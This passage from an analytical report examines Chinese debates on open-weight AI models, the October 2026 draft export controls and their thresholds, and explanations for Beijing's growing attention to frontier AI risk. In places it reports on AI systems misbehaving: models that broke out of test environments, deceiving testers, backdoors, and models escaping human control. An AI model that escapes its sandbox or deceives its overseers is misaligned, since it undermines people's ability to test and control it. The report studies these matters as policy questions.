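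Open models also give China influence abroad. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

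Another argument concerns sovereignty. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May. A government office that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in China, but its developer could still cut off the service. If the office has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

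Companies also have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu AI, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with its open R1 model changed the leadership's mind. Foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese company may accept a model they can run themselves.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, argued in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that open weights help safety because testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more institutes and governments can look for dangers. That is an advantage, but testers who find a serious danger after release can only warn people about it.

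### The case for holding some models back

Gu also acknowledged the main objection, that neither the developer nor a regulator can see where the files have gone once people have modified them and passed them on.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that this matters little for now. The largest models need so much hardware that few people could run them on a scale that would threaten China. The United States could, but it already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing about rival governments than about criminals. A group that wants to break into a hospital's network needs to run only one copy, and it may be able to rent the hardware.

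Huang Li, whose research has state funding, therefore wants a negative list for open releases. The list would bar developers from publishing a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find security flaws in computer systems. The second condition would be very broad by 2026, since strong general-purpose coding models can find such flaws.

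Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school are less worried about current models and see no urgent need to regulate open-source AI, but they warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. According to Concordia AI, they found that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, track their spread or check foreign ones for backdoors. They propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Centre, where industry, safety experts and regulators would agree on methods and standards.

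The Tongji scholars would sort models by how capable they are and how far they could spread. At the court's roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University also proposed three tiers, but defined them by the controls that would apply.

| Proposal | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Zhang, Tongji University | Low capability or restricted distribution | Both civilian and harmful uses, but controllable spread | High capability, and a serious threat if malicious actors get the model |
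| Chen, Nankai University | Filing with a regulator | Export controls and a security assessment | No open release, or a very limited one |

The two proposals would work well together, because someone has to assign each model to one of Chen's tiers. A centre like Tongji's could do that, provided it tested models before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its spread is no longer "controllable", so a model that belonged in the middle tier could move to the highest.

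### From private meetings to a public draft

Officials were considering controls well before October. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks to June. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency was also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

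The ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should be able to download their weights. It also asked how to stop Western companies from acquiring China's technology and leading start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Officials discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to a Reuters report summarised in RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

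On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry asked for comments on 40 proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Their Announcement No. 48 also requires companies to register exports of those technologies while the ministries finish the catalogue. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

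| | Registration | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Proposal, open for comment until 15 November |
| Duty | Register before exporting a listed technology | Get a licence for restricted technologies, and don't export prohibited ones |
| End date | When the revised catalogue takes effect | None |

Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control that gives foreigners control of the technology. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. They have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, the ministry's spokesperson said in an interview published by 央视新闻.

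The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient and the recipient's country, the intended use of the technology, and the value of the deal. These details suit a sale to one foreign company, but officials would learn much less from them about an open release, where anyone could be a recipient. The announcement does not list safety test results among the main information required.

### Three ways to cross the line

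Under the draft, a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three tests. The Chinese magazine South Reviews (南风窗), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), lists them as follows:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of its training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and restrict those trained on the less sensitive "important data". Under one of its separate tests for agents, the draft would restrict technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of those tasks. It would prohibit exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure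 or core government work if they also met a performance standard.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to license a model to a foreign bank, which will run it on its own servers. The model has 1 trillion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 32 billion of them at a time (the "active parameters"). The developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For this model:

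6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one thirty-fifth of the compute threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the threshold with the same number of active parameters, the developer would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, but that would have to use more than 30 times as much compute as the initial training for the total to reach the threshold.

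| Test | The developer's model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Below the line |
| 2 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | Below the line |
| Top ten in the world | Depends on the ranking | Restricted if ninth, for example, but not if fourteenth |

The ranking therefore decides whether the developer needs a licence. Yuyuan Tantian praised the draft's numerical standards for sparing companies from guessing what regulators want, but this test still leaves some guesswork. A model can lead in coding and do poorly in medicine, and its rank may fall whenever a competitor releases a new model. A lower rank also doesn't make a model safer. If 11 models could all help an attacker break into a power company, the draft's capability test would cover only ten of them.

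The other two tests are easier to apply. According to South Reviews, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks among the world's top ten models, so it would be restricted if DeepSeek had not already published it.

### Open release gets the easier route

The announcement excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. That exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

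Future open releases of restricted technology would need a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically. The spokesperson, quoted by Xinhua, said such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. Licences would also be automatic for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Selling access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would not require an export licence.

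Under these rules, if the model in the example ranked ninth, its developer would normally need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse, to let the bank run a private copy. Publishing the weights for everyone, including the bank, would qualify for an automatic licence. From a safety perspective, publishing should face the stricter rule, because a company providing a private copy can at least choose the customer, write limits into the contract and check how the customer uses the model.

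The prohibited category might still stop some dangerous releases. It includes technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. The prohibition's effect depends largely on whether officials apply it to general-purpose models that can write malicious code or only to tools built for that purpose. Many strong coding models could become illegal to publish if general-purpose models are included, but otherwise a developer could publish a model with the same ability under an automatic licence.

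The draft is therefore much milder on open weights than Chen's proposal or the strictest option from the summer talks. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the 2025 American rule on model exports also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted open weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule before it took effect. The Chinese ministry says it drew on international practice but doesn't name the American rule.

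### What companies have done

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests that companies treat open publication as an export they have to register, and that registration has not delayed them much. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available for download by the same date, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

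Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had revised some of the AI entries since the first draft in response to companies' concerns. They were now mainly asking for clearer instructions on how to comply. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the registration duty continues until a final catalogue takes effect.

Developers can also limit the danger themselves by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. Outsiders can test a model during such a period, while the developer can still fix it or withhold the weights. Eleven days is short for finding rare behaviour, though, and Moonshot uploaded the weights a day ahead of schedule. A longer delay would help only if the developer had decided in advance which test results would stop publication.

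Some companies keep their strongest models closed, often for commercial reasons. ByteDance has not published its Doubao models, and Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers were more concerned with revenue. A company that keeps a model closed for revenue may publish it when the market changes.

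### Safety, protection or bargaining?

Chinese officials justify the controls partly on safety grounds. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that AI-generated malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and could endanger national and common human security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson also said the controls would help keep AI "under human control". The concern about cyberattacks is credible, since Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was already almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE. But the controls would apply only to exports, so they would not stop a criminal in China from using the same model.

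央视新闻 also quotes the spokesperson as saying that the revision would prevent "技术失控", or technology getting out of control. The passage covers AI, biomedicine and solar power together. Solar panels cannot escape human control on their own, so the phrase must refer at least partly to technology reaching the wrong people. Elsewhere in the interview, the spokesperson applied the term to AI specifically, but gave no example of a system escaping human control.

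Protecting Chinese technology explains more of the draft's details. The draft would restrict advanced chip designs and systems for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, but any danger from these technologies does not depend on foreign ownership. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they become outdated. This suits a list of commercial secrets, but a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the purpose was to prevent the outflow of core technologies and ensure national security.

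Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, developed its technology in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. South Reviews argues that the affair was an important impetus for the new controls. The registration duty would cover a similar sale, because foreigners would gain control of the technology.

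Bargaining with Washington was probably another reason for the controls, though the evidence for it is weaker. South Reviews describes them as giving China a bargaining chip and a bottom line in international talks on AI, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents them as part of the competition with the United States. Washington blocked foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models on 12 June but had revoked that order by early July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. Beijing kept drafting the controls after the order was revoked, so they were not only a response to it.

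The spokesperson denied that the controls targeted any country. But the ministry promised to make exports easier for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the United States has not joined. China could therefore use the licences to reward its partners, even if it never used them to block the export of a dangerous model.

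## Which explanations of the shift fit the record

Analysts have given five main reasons why Chinese officials began to write about frontier risks: AI models became stronger, well-connected scientists made the case, foreign governments set an example, incidents caused alarm, and Beijing wanted to lead in writing the world's rules. Each reason implies an order of events, so it can be partly checked against the dates. Official warnings began between 2023 and September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its framework. They became much more specific in 2025 and 2026, possibly for different reasons.

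### Stronger models and the effect of DeepSeek-R1

If stronger models caused the shift, officials should express more concern soon after major advances and refer to the new abilities. Geopolitechs attributes version 2.0 of the framework to new risks that arose as large models turned into agents and small open models made the technology easier to use. Sheehan and Singer also link that version to the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

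ChatGPT's launch is a better explanation for the shift than the release of R1, DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model. Kwan Yee Ng told the Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier safety took off in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT cannot account for the first warnings, though, because a science ministry committee had asked for AI to remain under human control in 2021. R1 came out in January 2025, too late to have started the shift. By then the Central Committee had called for AI safety oversight, TC260 had published its first framework, and 17 companies had signed safety commitments. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) had described the change five months before R1 appeared.

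R1 did change policy, mostly in other ways. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes leaders who seemed surprised by the model's success and gained confidence from it. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to use DeepSeek's models, even though many were deep in debt. Officials also became more protective. Zhejiang provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These measures keep valuable knowledge in China but don't make models easier to control.

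Singer and Sheehan fit R1 into a broader theory, in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Condition of Chinese AI and the economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with steady growth | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, with a strong recovery in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
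| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules for generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Strong models but a weak economy | Uncertain |

The theory explains the binding rules well, including the CAC's retreat on generative AI in 2023. It explains the frontier warnings poorly, because they began in the third period, when officials were trying to help companies catch up. The warnings may still be compatible with that aim, since a warning in a voluntary document placed almost no burden on those companies. The theory is hard to test for the period after R1, because its two driving forces now push policy in opposite directions, and either tighter or looser rules would be consistent with it.

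R1 could still plausibly have raised concern about safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders may worry more about a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory than about foreign products that most citizens cannot use. The Politburo's study session took place three months after R1, and version 2.0 of the framework followed that September. This timing is weak evidence, because developers release better models so often that almost any policy document closely follows one. The change in content is better evidence, because TC260 discussed the criminal misuse of open models in 2025 but not in 2024, as one would expect if officials were responding to DeepSeek and its rivals.

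### Scientists, summits and foreign institutes

Singer and colleagues make the main case for persuasion by experts. If they are right, officials should adopt ideas after scientists and advisers raise them. This happened repeatedly. Zeng Yi and others warned about extinction in 2023, a year before the Central Committee's clause on AI safety. In January 2026 the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published a dialogue with Zeng about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). Ten months later the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about human survival.

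But experts would speak first under almost any explanation, because they can speculate more freely than officials can. A harder test of their influence is whether officials adopted proposals they had no other reason to adopt. They have not adopted the main ones. The scientists wanted firm red lines and much more spending on safety research, and no official text has set either. The Central Committee's clause is also less clearly the experts' work than its timing suggests. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province did call for research on "frontier safety technology" in a *People's Daily* article about the same clause, so some officials were using the experts' vocabulary. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic debates seemed to have limited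 influence on policy.

The third explanation is that China wanted to match foreign summits and safety institutes. If so, Chinese versions should have followed soon after the foreign originals, and they did. CnAISDA appeared 15 months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and the Chinese companies made their commitments seven months after the Seoul pledge.

The wish to match foreign institutes can explain why China created a counterpart to them, but not why its warnings continued as interest elsewhere faded. Donald Trump cancelled the previous administration's order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Chinese official language became stronger over the same year.

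### Incidents and American cyber models

If incidents drove the shift, we would expect few official warnings before the first serious cases, then a rapid increase, with much more about hacking and models escaping. This explanation doesn't fit 2023 and 2024, but it fits 2026 much better. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 lists automated, large-scale cyberattacks first among the new risks, and the main text cites models that broke out of their test environments.

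Some of the preparation, however, began before Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February, and TC260 announced its AI safety working group in March. Not every later project addressed the risks that Mythos had exposed, either. The safety benchmark that Chen reported in July dealt with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Mythos and the sandbox escapes probably changed the emphasis of work already under way.

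### Leading the world's rules

The last explanation treats safety as a way to gain influence. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. Some Chinese writers are more ambitious. In the *People's Daily* article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, Chen Zhimin (2026) describes how China can lead global AI governance through its ideas, institutions and practical projects.

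If this was the main motive, the warnings should be strongest in texts for foreign readers and should appear around diplomatic events. Several warnings fit this pattern. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and Xi spoke about human control to an international audience. This explanation also fits 2025 better than the previous one, about foreign institutes, because the American retreat gave China an opening. Singer and colleagues saw a possible "leadership vacuum" that China could partly fill.

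The most detailed warnings are in TC260's framework, whose main readers are Chinese ministries and companies. This counts against the explanation that China raised these risks to gain influence among developing countries. Warnings about deceptive models would also add little to that effort. Chen Zhimin's article gives far more space to equal participation, access to technology and training, which these countries want more.

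The *Qiushi* article of 16 November 2026 could support either view. It appeared in Chinese in a journal for Party officials, but it was about global governance, and Xi met Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen three days later.

### What the dates can settle

| Explanation | Official warnings should follow | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Major advances | Fits ChatGPT but not DeepSeek-R1 | Fits well |
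| Persuasion by experts | Experts' statements | Fits | Fits, but officials left out the main demands |
| Foreign summits and institutes | Foreign examples | Fits | Fits badly, because foreign interest declined |
| Incidents and American cyber models | Serious incidents | Does not fit | Fits from spring 2026 |
| Leading global rule-making | Diplomatic openings | Fits partly | Fits partly |

Persuasion and foreign example cannot be separated for the first period, because the same few people attended the foreign meetings, advised the government and built the Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes. Xue Lan or Andrew Yao could cite a foreign institute when making the case in China, and their standing there made them useful abroad. Singer and colleagues use both explanations for CnAISDA, writing that advisers built it and that the government wanted a place in global discussions.

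The incidents of 2026 happened because models had become more capable, so stronger models and incidents are almost the same explanation for that year. The influence of American models is also hard to separate from that of Chinese ones. Zhou Li (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. An official who worried about AI hacking that autumn could have had either country's models in mind, although Chen Yixin, the security minister, named only American ones.

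The most likely explanation combines several causes. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, experts supplied much of the language, and the summits gave the government a reason to support those experts. Later models then did some of what the experts had predicted when they were tested. The wish to match foreign institutes is the only cause that clearly weakened over time.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics think these explanations exaggerate the shift. Their simplest argument is that officials added frontier risks to their agenda but kept content control. Even Sheehan and Singer, who are fairly hopeful, expect political content to remain at the centre of the binding rules. The CAC has become somewhat less strict with chatbots since 2023, but not necessarily because its priorities changed. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer threatens the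 Party less than a post that spreads to millions. The CAC also seems more confident that companies can control their models' output.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project goes further, arguing that much of what China calls AI safety is political security. Colville examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the generative AI standard helped write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed no programmes and included praise for the government's work. The answer from Alibaba's model listed some, with a reminder about national unity.

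Colville's most serious objection is that some AI safety researchers include helping authoritarian governments manipulate information among AI's catastrophic risks. By that definition, a Chinese company that follows its government's safety standard more closely could increase a danger that foreign researchers want to reduce. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

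This is a strong argument about the binding standard, but it does not show that officials are indifferent to runaway AI. The party's concern with control gives it its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls. An interviewee who spoke to the China Media Project in 2024 also thought that the leadership no longer saw AI mainly as a public opinion problem that it could leave to the CAC. The interviewee noted that the Central Committee's clause was the first at such a high level to use "AI safety" in the sense of public safety.

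A third objection is that frontier warnings can win China credit abroad without requiring any company to change its plans, so officials can make them stronger every year whether or not they are worried. The best answer would be evidence of a sacrifice. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, uses this kind of evidence to argue that Chinese leaders really do care about climate change. If they wanted only energy security, Chan reasons, they would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. The equivalent for AI would be a sacrifice that neither censorship nor industrial policy required, such as delaying a leading Chinese model because it had deceived its testers, but no such case is publicly known.

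Chan's comparison is also a reason for patience. China reached its turning point on climate only in the late 2000s, and Chan thinks AI safety, like climate, will have to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand.

The last sceptical argument is about priorities. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026), Lee says Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main Chinese argument is about control versus speed. The security ministry and the CAC want to keep control of information and data, and the planning agency and the industry ministry want AI adopted quickly. Under the "AI+" programme, use of agents and similar products should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Neither camp's main goal requires slower frontier development, and Lee finds little sign in the armed forces' public doctrine that they want restraint either.

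TC260's latest framework supports this reading by calling innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务), as does CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

Officials may rank the risk low partly because they trust the state to deal with it. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Straits Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. China's government could probably do all of this faster than most governments. But it would have to notice the problem first, and it could not switch off copies of an open-weight model running abroad.

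### The case for optimism

MIRI bases its optimism on what Chinese officials and scientists have said. Its April 2026 memo cites a January 2025 Davos speech in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. It also cites The Economist, which called the Central Committee's 2024 decision Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the "doomers" seriously.

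The memo shows that Chinese officials have often asked for international talks on AI, including talks about control. It offers much less support for the halt to superintelligence that MIRI wants. None of the official statements in it proposes stopping or slowing development, and several are mainly about giving the United Nations a larger role. Because the memo is a list of promising quotations, it also doesn't show how often officials said the opposite.

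The Carnegie Endowment's researchers are more cautious. Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA's launch a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. They think ideas about safety can spread between rival countries without a treaty, as long as each country thinks they serve its own interests, and give the Chinese companies' commitments as an example. Sheehan and Singer are hopeful about technical standards and tests, which could make models safer without heavy new regulation. They accept that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, but think the growing technical detail may be turning what was mostly symbolic language into something more serious.

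*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical of slowing AI development but did not reject the idea. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported this, but the government did not respond. The response turned angry in September, when Dario Amodei combined the same idea with criticism of the Communist Party and a call for tighter chip controls. Most of the official replies were about how Amodei had described China, so they reveal little about the government's view of a slowdown.

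The comparison is useful, although a government can also ignore a proposal because it expects the proposal to fail. Sheehan and Zhuang add that some influential advisers told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slower pace. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and advisers who talk to an American think tank may be more open to slowing down than those who don't.

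*Qiushi* then published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (2026), which said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that the article may express only the journal's own view and does not call for slowing down.

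The warning takes up one sentence of a long article. The same paragraph also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the article later criticises export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. The article is good evidence that a Party journal can now present an AI takeover as a serious possibility, but it does little to show that this concern has overtaken older ones.

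Lee and the Carnegie researchers agree that China has a community of experts concerned with frontier risks and that growth comes first for now. They differ mainly over what is likely to happen next. Sheehan and Singer expect binding standards, which would give those experts more influence, while Lee stresses how much of developers' attention already goes to political content. A binding standard on deception or loss of control would support the Carnegie view if regulators enforced it.

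### The evidence that is missing

The most important gap in the public record is the government's internal discussions. The public sees a speech or a summary of a Politburo session, but not the drafts, briefing papers or objections. A record of who proposed the 2024 clause on AI safety, and what evidence they used, could show whether advisers had persuaded the leadership or whether officials had added AI to an existing list of public safety problems. It might also show whether officials discussed the Bletchley summit.

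Enforcement records would help to test the argument that the warnings commit officials to little, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. If the full records showed that it had never held back a model for deceiving testers, even after several years of warnings, the sceptics' argument would be much stronger.

Budgets would show priorities more directly, but there is no known public figure for how much state institutes spend on testing for loss of control compared with testing for forbidden content. Companies also withhold information. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If regulators receive those results, they may know much more about these risks than their public documents suggest.
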